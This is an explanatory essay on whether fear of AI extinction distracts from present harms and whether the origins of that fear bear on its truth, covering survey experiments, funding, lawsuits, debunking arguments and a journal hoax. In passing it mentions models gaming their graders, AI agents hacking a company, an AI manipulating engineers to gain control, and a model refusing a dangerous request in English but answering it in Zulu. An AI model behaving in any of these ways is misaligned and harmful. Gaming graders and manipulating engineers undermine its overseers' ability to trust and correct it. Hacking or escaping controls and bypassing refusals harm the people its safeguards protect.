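Critics who object to talk of extinction often care less about its origins than about the issues it displaces. In June 2023, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. In October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". *Attention on existential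 risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects these and similar remarks.

Nancy Jecker and four other bioethicists made the argument in a 2024 paper and summarised it for a medical journal's blog. In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues argue that bias, misinformation and threats to privacy seem trivial next to the end of humanity, and ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They add that talk of an apocalypse leads investors to fund philosophers who study future catastrophes.

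James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes the broadest version of the claim in Noema. He says that attention, resources and "even our regulatory frameworks" are turning towards a machine that doesn't exist. Meanwhile, handheld devices set the pace for Amazon's warehouse workers, and content moderators in poor countries suffer trauma from the material they watch to make AI safe for others.

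*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that the usual contrast between distant and immediate harms leaves out much of what people in poorer countries face, such as the misinformation that Kenya suffered before modern chatbots existed. On this view, both sides of the debate could be neglecting the same people.

People with different interests have used the same argument. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". The argument suited Meta, which has opposed laws aimed at catastrophic risk. That doesn't make the argument wrong, just as Musk's motives don't make his warnings wrong.

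Critics rarely explain how the crowding-out would work. *Attention on existential risk from AI* identifies one attempt, by four researchers who wrote in Noema in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. This is plausible, but extinction could draw attention from unrelated subjects, such as football, rather than from algorithmic bias. Interest in one danger of AI could also make people curious about the others.

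*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds a similar gap in the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, in which case the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

### Five headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the first half of 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

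Participants were assigned to one of four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read five about harms AI is doing now, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are in the next ten years, and how much impact each would have.

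The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The last column is a P value, the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi corrected it because they tested dozens of hypotheses. By convention, a result below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|
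| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
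| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, which is direct evidence that warnings can spread the fear, though five headlines raised the average rating by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think AI less capable of causing harm now. In the first experiment they made people think it more capable of doing so, so alarm about the future seems to have increased alarm about the present. Participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

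One result points weakly towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. But participants in the third experiment rated every immediate harm, while those in the second rated only one each. Rating a whole list may itself remind people that these harms matter, which could have hidden a distraction effect.

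Hoes and Gilardi have been more careful about what they conclude than people on the safety side. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the same experiments that the claim about distraction "simply is not true".

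Whittaker and Buolamwini, however, were talking about regulation and resources. A survey participant can give every danger a ten, because rating one highly doesn't require rating another lower, but a minister with time for only one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. The ratings don't measure those choices, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, likewise notes that the experiments leave the question open for funding and regulatory attention.

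The experiments also measured opinions immediately after a single reading. They can't show what happens after years of coverage, or when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about wrongful arrests.

### Voters and experts

Fear of extinction from AI seems unlikely to crowd out other issues in public opinion, because most voters who hold it still rank at least two other issues above AI. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

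Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, anyone who wants public support for strict rules on AI has a practical reason to talk about present harms, whatever they fear most themselves.

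Experts' worries are also spread widely. Saeri and colleagues asked each of their experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most over the next five years, and no area crowded out the rest. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most popular choice, at 27%. Concentrated power got 23.5%, disinformation 22%, and dangerous capabilities, the category closest to takeover, 21.6%.

### Money and searches

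*Attention on existential risk from AI* looked at whether concern about existential risk crowds out other concerns about AI, using evidence other than opinion polls and data up to late 2023. The author works in AI governance and is closer to the safety camp. The author calls each piece of evidence weak on its own.

Google searches for most critics of present-day AI held steady or rose after the risk of extinction from AI reached the news that spring. In a simple statistical model that controlled for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and fewer about copyright. For most of the other subjects, the association was too small to distinguish from zero. The model omits many factors that could have affected both kinds of search, so these results are weak evidence.

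Grants are a better test of Buolamwini's complaint about resources, and her own organisation received a larger one after the wave of warnings. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from about $114,000 to about $443,000 a year.

AI safety still receives far more money than work on fairness, but whether it takes money from that work depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Coefficient Giving's other causes are mostly ones like global health and farm animal welfare, so if it stopped funding AI safety, the Algorithmic Justice League probably wouldn't get the money. AI safety is more likely to draw people away from fairness work than to draw money away from it, since a computer science student who goes to work on the risk of AI takeover can't spend the same years auditing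 welfare software.

### Laws, speeches and lawsuits

Both sides can read the same record in their own favour. Suppose a parliament holds ten hearings on AI one year, eight about present harms and two about catastrophe. Interest in AI grows, and the next year it holds twenty, twelve about present harms and eight about catastrophe. The share about present harms has fallen from 80% to 60%, which looks like crowding out, but their number has risen by half. To decide who is right, one would have to know how many hearings on present harms the parliament would have held if nobody had mentioned catastrophe.

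O'Sullivan's examples have this ambiguity. He says that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but reserved its strongest requirements for companies training the largest models. That is a fair criticism of the order's emphasis, but the order also covered bias, fraud and privacy, and Buolamwini herself called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump opposed both its protections against discrimination and its safeguards against catastrophe, and ended them together when he revoked the order in January 2025.

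His British example is stronger. The government built a well-funded institute whose mandate, he says, centres on extreme risks. At the summit it held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk were about catastrophic or existential dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable only if those bodies do the work, and otherwise it becomes an excuse. A House of Lords committee later warned that exaggerated fears of extinction must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

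One fear does not seem to have simply replaced another in the autumn of 2026. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press described the complaints in October in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The lawsuits concern present harms to particular people, and are among the most serious legal action any AI company has faced.

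On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office, that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon improve itself without human direction.

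Burnham's proposed agreement, the "Manchester Compact", would also cover incident disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use. Depending on details that nobody has yet agreed on, companies might have to report a chatbot that encouraged a suicide as well as one that escaped its controls, so some of the rules could serve both camps.

The lawsuits are good evidence that talk of extinction has not silenced other concerns. They are weaker evidence against partial crowding out, because the attorneys general and the prime minister have different jobs, staffs and budgets, so a speech in London doesn't take lawyers away from an American state. Crowding out should be easiest to find inside a single institution with limited time, such as a legislature or a regulator.

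Colorado comes closest to such a case. Its legislators weakened the state's law against AI bias before it took effect, so people exposed to present harms lost protection they had been promised. Musk's company xAI had openly challenged the law in court, so it didn't need a cover, though an extreme critic might say Musk's years of warnings about extinction served as one.

Britain may provide a better test. A parliamentary committee called in September for a dedicated AI bill, and Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. If ministers spend 2027 negotiating about control of superintelligence while a bill that would have protected tenants or job applicants waits, the critics will have a specific example to cite. They would still need to show that the bill would otherwise have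 passed, because British governments had already put off such a law before anyone proposed the compact.

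## What the origin of a fear shows about its truth

A minister who has to choose between a bill for tenants and a treaty on superintelligence needs to know whether the danger is real. The projection critique offers an explanation of why rich men would fear a takeover. Someone who concludes from this that there is nothing to fear is judging the belief by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. Philosophers call this the genetic fallacy, but they disagree about how often it is really a fallacy.

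### Smoking bans and Ouija boards

The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives a clear example of the genetic fallacy in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry publicized this when other countries considered bans much later. The history was accurate but irrelevant, because the evidence that smoking kills is overwhelming, regardless of who first collected it.

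Boudry's other example is the Ouija board, on which a glass spells out messages although nobody at the table feels they are pushing it. Psychologists have found that people make tiny muscle movements without noticing. This doesn't strictly rule out a ghost, but anyone who believed in the ghost only because the glass moved has lost their reason to. Boudry concludes that a belief's origin matters a great deal when the belief has little other support, and hardly at all when it has plenty.

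A bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is unreliable but still right half the time. A belief's source shows that the belief is probably false only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right. Klement lists rejecting a belief because of the believer's class, gender or race as a standard example of the genetic fallacy, unless someone can show that the group is anti-reliable.

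A critic who argues that there will be no AI takeover because the people who fear one are affluent white men has to show that such men are usually wrong when they are afraid. The white male effect, the tendency of white men to rate risks lower than other people do, is if anything a reason to take notice when some of them are alarmed.

Klement allows one use of origins that helps the critics. People often treat the existence of a belief as evidence that it is true. For example, they argue that there must be something in the fear of AI because so many distinguished scientists share it. This assumes that the best explanation of the scientists' fear is that they have noticed a real danger. A critic can fairly reply with a better explanation, even one about class or culture, and the argument then fails, though the fear may still be justified. The one-sentence statement of 2023 is open to this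 reply because it gave no reasons and relied on its signatories. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is much less open to it because it sets out its reasons.

### What an alarm is worth

A debunking argument challenges a belief by pointing to the process that produced it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of people's values to undermine those values. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* has a simpler example, a virus that makes people believe that sunlight is extremely dangerous. A woman who learns she has the virus should stop trusting her fear. But she has learned nothing about sunlight, and if her doctor shows her the figures on skin cancer, she should take them as seriously as anybody else would.

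Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI poses a serious risk, and then hears experts warn about it. Of 1,000 worlds like hers, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. If experts give the warning in 80% of the dangerous worlds and 80% of the safe ones, she could be in any of 160 dangerous worlds or 640 safe ones, so the chance of danger is 160 out of 800, still 20%. If they give it in 80% of the dangerous worlds but only 40% of the safe ones, the numbers are 160 and 320, and her estimate should rise to 33%.

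| Chance of an alarm if the risk is real | Chance of an alarm if it is not | Belief after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 11% |

The top row shows full debunking, in which the experts' psychology makes them sound the alarm equally often whether or not there is a danger. A reader who had reached 33% and then completely accepted the projection critique should go back to 20%, but no lower. Her estimate would fall below 20% only in the bottom row, where the experts are anti-reliable in Klement's sense, and no critic has shown that they are. If projection explains part of the fear, something like the 25% row is more realistic.

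Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach their views separately. Two such experts, each with the odds in the 33% row, would raise her belief to 50%. If the second only repeats the first, her belief stays at 33%. Many people in AI safety read the same forums and learned from the same colleagues, so a long list of their signatures is weaker evidence than its length suggests, even if none of them is projecting.

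Suppose she then sees a test result that is three times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. Her estimate that the risk is real rises from 20% to 43%, and debunking the experts doesn't lower that figure. She can check the arithmetic of the coffee robot herself. She has to trust somebody about experiments, and the experimenters' outlook may affect which tests they run. But other people can repeat a test, as one researcher did when he looked for reward-seeking in the Olmo model and didn't find it.

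The case for AI risk falls somewhere between the smoking and Ouija board examples, and it has moved closer to smoking. In 2015 it consisted mostly of thought experiments and the judgment of people who found them convincing, so it was reasonable to ask who those people were. Since then, researchers have measured models acting to satisfy their graders, and OpenAI's agents have hacked another company. Predicting a takeover from this evidence still depends heavily on judgment. Christiano calls his own estimate subjective, and anyone who adopts it on his authority has good reason to ask how he arrived at it.

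Yudkowsky drew much the same line in *The Genetic Fallacy*, a blog post from 2008. He wrote that psychoanalysing the people involved reveals little about a technical question, and that "if technical arguments exist, they get priority." He thinks people should consider the source of a belief when clear evidence is lacking. The rule is convenient for him, since critics psychoanalyse him too, but it seems right. He also warns that anyone who stops trusting a source should be extremely suspicious if all the ideas they got from it still turn out to be correct. A programmer who shares his worry about AI, but first got it from the Terminator and has since found much better reasons for it, should therefore go over those reasons again.

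### Too many explanations

Debunking a fear also requires correctly identifying where it came from, and writers have proposed many origins. Pinker blames male psychology, Kielos-Marçal patriarchy, Chiang capitalism, and Cave the fear of losing rank. Others point to the structure of the human mind, religion or race.

Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, gives the most general explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *The real reason we’re afraid of robots*. She argues that people instinctively put objects and minds in separate categories, which is why we are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself but not when a person gets up and walks to the fridge. A machine that seems to think fits neither category, so people credit it with an immaterial mind. This mixture of object and mind frightens them, and they project their fear onto the machine, so that it seems menacing.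 Berent points out that stories about the golem, a clay servant in Jewish legend that rebels, are much older than computers.

Berent concedes that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible. She argues that it is unlikely, citing evidence of what AI could do at the time. When asked for restaurants that were not McDonald's, Apple's Siri listed McDonald's restaurants. She also doubts that a Tesla that couldn't reliably avoid an unfamiliar obstacle would decide to hijack itself. This is the right kind of argument, but the examples are now out of date.

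Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, traces the ideas to Jewish and Christian prophecy. He coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a genre of popular science books in which intelligent machines first create a paradise and people later upload their minds into machines to survive. In these books, as in the prophecies, believers leave a corrupt world of bodies for a purer one. The two are strikingly similar, but mainly in the hope they offer, so the similarity better explains why somebody might long for superintelligence than why somebody might dread it.

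Syed Mustafa Ali, who teaches computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks Geraci left out race. In *“White Crisis” and/as “Existential Risk,” or the Entangled Apocalypticism of Artificial Intelligence*, Ali (2019) uses "White Crisis" for the anxiety white people feel when others challenge their dominance. One of his examples is a 1920 book by Lothrop Stoddard, whose work a New York critic recalled on seeing Capek's Robots revolt. Ali suggests that talk of existential risk is a strategy for preserving white power, "albeit possibly one that is merely rhetorical".

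Ali's evidence goes back to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century monk who divided history into three ages and identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist, and includes Columbus, who shared some of Joachim's ideas. A likeness across eight centuries is weak evidence of what worries a programmer today. A smaller example is more convincing. In 2017 the British edition of Wired ran an article on "Earth's Guardians" who were "here to save us", with a photograph of six people, all white, which is fair evidence of whom a magazine pictures as rescuers. Ali claims only that White Crisis contributes to these ideas, and he says they should be judged on political rather than scientific grounds. He therefore leaves open whether the machines are dangerous.

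These explanations predict different things. If Berent is right, almost everyone should find the idea of a robot takeover frightening, because psychologists have found the underlying intuition in all kinds of societies. If Geraci is right, the fear should be strongest where Judaism and Christianity shaped the culture. If Ali is right, it should be strongest among white people in the West. In YouGov's poll, white Americans were the least likely to be very concerned about extinction, which fits Berent's explanation much better than Ali's. Ali could reply that he is writing about the people who produce the ideas rather than the public. Testing that would mean comparing white and non-white AI researchers.

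Several of the explanations could be true at once. A man might have the intuitions Berent describes, the religious background Geraci describes and a company whose behavior he projects onto AI. But when half a dozen explanations fit the same fear about equally well, the fit is weak evidence for any one of them. Alexander made the same complaint about Chiang. Debunkers also tend to leave out the rival explanation that some people are afraid because they looked at the evidence and found it alarming.

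### The unworried have motives too

Anyone who judges fears about AI by the background and interests of the people who hold them has to judge scepticism the same way. LeCun worked for Facebook when he told the public not to fear the Terminator, Clegg worked for Meta when he warned against speculation, and Andreessen invests in technology companies. Pinker is a male professor at Harvard, no less privileged than Bostrom was at Oxford. Researchers who put present harms first have careers that depend on people caring about those harms.

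The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. If a company's chief scientist would call the danger nonsense with probability 0.9 whether or not it was real, a reader who thought the danger 20% likely should still think so after hearing him. If he would say it with probability 0.9 when there is no danger but only 0.6 when there is, her belief should fall to 14%. His salary doesn't affect whether his arguments are sound in either case. For example, LeCun was right that a robot that has already delivered its coffee gains nothing by disabling its off switch, and he would still have been right if Facebook had paid him to say so.

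Berent's explanation can undermine the sceptics' view too. Someone who feels that minds cannot come from matter may find it absurd that a computer could outwit a general, and dismiss the danger only for that reason.

We can't assume that everyone's biases cancel out, because nobody has measured them and they may not be equal. A statement that goes against the speaker's interests probably deserves a little more weight, because fewer people would make it if they doubted it. Klement gives the example of a politician who supports gun control even though she loses donations for it. He says people may admire her for this, but it doesn't follow that she is right. This reasoning is harder to apply to the heads of AI companies, since a warning about their product may also advertise it.

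### What a narrow group might overlook

Feminist philosophers of science have a better argument than debunking. Sandra Harding, a leading defender of standpoint theory, argued that research should start from the lives of people with less power, who often have to notice things that the powerful can ignore. In her work on situated knowledges, Haraway similarly argued that people learn more by combining partial views than by pretending to see from no particular position. She also warned against romanticising the views of the powerless, who can be wrong like anyone else.

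Opponents accuse the theory of relativism. In Areo Magazine's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018), Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian write that it gives each identity its own truths, which privileged people supposedly cannot reach. Some scholars may believe that, but the argument doesn't depend on it. If a cleaner points out that someone has locked the fire door, a billionaire can check by trying the handle. The cleaner's position made her more likely to notice, but the evidence is the same for both of them. This version also avoids the genetic fallacy, because it uses people's backgrounds to explain which ideas occur to them and evidence to decide whether those ideas are true.

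Suppose ten similar testers each have a 10% chance of noticing an ordinary flaw in an AI system. If they work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 65%. Now suppose the system has a second flaw that none of them would ever notice. Hiring ten more people like them won't help, but replacing two of the ten with people who each have a 40% chance of noticing the second flaw raises the chance of finding it from zero to 64%. If the two newcomers can't find the ordinary flaw, the chance of finding it falls from 65% to 57%, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

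Whether AI safety has blind spots like this is an empirical question, but it isn't hard to suggest some.

Data annotators, who earn far less than technical staff, know which bad answers get approved when they are rushing to meet a quota. If models learn to give whatever answers graders approve, rushed grading is a safety problem, and annotators could be the first to report it if they could do so without losing their jobs.

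People who work in women's refuges know how one person can gain control of another with little or no violence, by cutting off her friends, taking over her money and making her doubt her own memory. An AI that did this to a handful of engineers might not need to hack anything. One safeguard would be to bar anyone who can switch a system off from relying on that system alone for advice.

A union organiser might look at an automated power station and ask who is left to refuse an order, then bargain for a minimum number of staff with the right to refuse. A tester who grew up speaking Zulu might find that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Zulu.

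Safety researchers may well have thought of some of these already. At least one outsider was early, since Gopnik suggested caregiving as a model for AI two years before Hinton did. But Gopnik studies child development, which explains her idea at least as well as her sex does. A woman who has the same degree as her male colleagues and works at the same company may share most of their blind spots.

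To test the theory, a company could plant 20 flaws in a model and its safeguards and give several teams the same time, pay and technical help to find them. One team would consist of the usual safety researchers, another of well-off men from other professions, and another of women, poorer people and people from outside the West. The well-off men are needed for comparison because newcomers might help whatever their sex or class. The organisers should count false alarms as well as real flaws found. The company can only plant flaws that somebody there has already imagined, so the teams should also predict what will go wrong in the next two years, and the organisers should check those predictions when the two years are over.

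If the theory is right, it still doesn't justify dismissing the risk of an AI takeover. Debunking removes a reason to be afraid, but a more varied group would probably add dangers to the list, some of which might be new ways of losing control of AI.

### The hoax

In 2018 Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian submitted "Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary", the parody of the projection critique, to the journal Feminist Theory under the name Stephanie Moore. It was one of their 20 hoax papers, seven of which were accepted before they stopped. The three wanted to see whether a journal would publish incoherent theory that treated whiteness, maleness, science and reason as oppressive.

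The decision letter, which Boghossian and colleagues published with the paper, is dated 17 July 2018. It says that two experts had reviewed the paper, found it "a strong piece" and suggested minor revisions. The only comment below the letter asks the writer to shorten the paper and follow the journal's requirements. The journal invited her to revise and resubmit it, but had not made a final decision when the hoaxers went public. According to Areo Magazine, there were no other comments, so nobody outside the journal knows what the reviewers thought of the argument.

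The reviewers should have asked for more than cuts. The paper says that a superintelligence capable of containing every point of view "must be at its core fundamentally irrational", but doesn't explain what an engineer would build. It also asserts that white men are creating AI because they are losing confidence in their ability to control women and other marginalised groups. It offers no survey or interview to support this, and a careful reviewer would have asked for one. Sincere versions of the critique often lack such evidence too.

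The paper is less absurd than its authors' summary, which describes it as calling for AI to be "given control over humanity". It attacks Torres at length, who had discussed putting a friendly superintelligence in charge of the world, and concludes that people do not need a superintelligent "instrument of 'control'". Some of its other points are sound, such as the finding that AI systems pick up prejudices from the text they learn from. It even cites Pinker's remark about alpha males to support its case.

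Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found that the hoaxers had similarly exaggerated what several of their other papers said, though he does not discuss the AI paper. They said that one paper recommended training men like dogs, but the paper calls the training "purely metaphorical". Cole, who lists Pinker among the project's supporters, suspects that the three hoaxers misremembered their own work and did not mean to deceive anyone.

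The result is some evidence of a careless review at one journal, but it is hard to infer more because the hoaxers sent no comparable nonsense to journals in other fields. A reviewer at Feminist Theory was "extremely sympathetic" to another of the hoaxes, which borrowed from *Mein Kampf*, but would not recommend publishing it as it stood. Lagerspetz (2020), in *The Grievance Studies Affair Project*, points out that the three hoaxers learned to write acceptable papers by following reviewers' advice, until it became harder to distinguish a hoax from a serious paper. The hoaxers themselves deny that they showed academia to be corrupt.

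Some replies to the hoax were also about origins. Spruce, Breslow and Ojeda (2018), at the London School of Economics, placed it in a history of attacks on the study of gender, sexuality and race. That history may explain why the three hoaxers did it, but it doesn't make the peer review of their papers any better. Cole reports that Spruce and her co-authors also noticed that the hoaxers had misdescribed their own papers. This objection is much stronger because anyone can check it by reading the papers.

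The same reasoning applies to the thesis that the hoax mocks. Three people wrote the argument without believing it, but an insincere argument can have a true conclusion, just as a frightened billionaire can be right about AI. The hoax may discredit the reviewers' approval, though. If they would have praised any paper with the right politics, their praise is as weak a piece of evidence as a warning that experts would give in any case. The idea that powerful men fear being treated as they have treated others is then as likely as it was before the letter arrived, and it still needs evidence from the men themselves.
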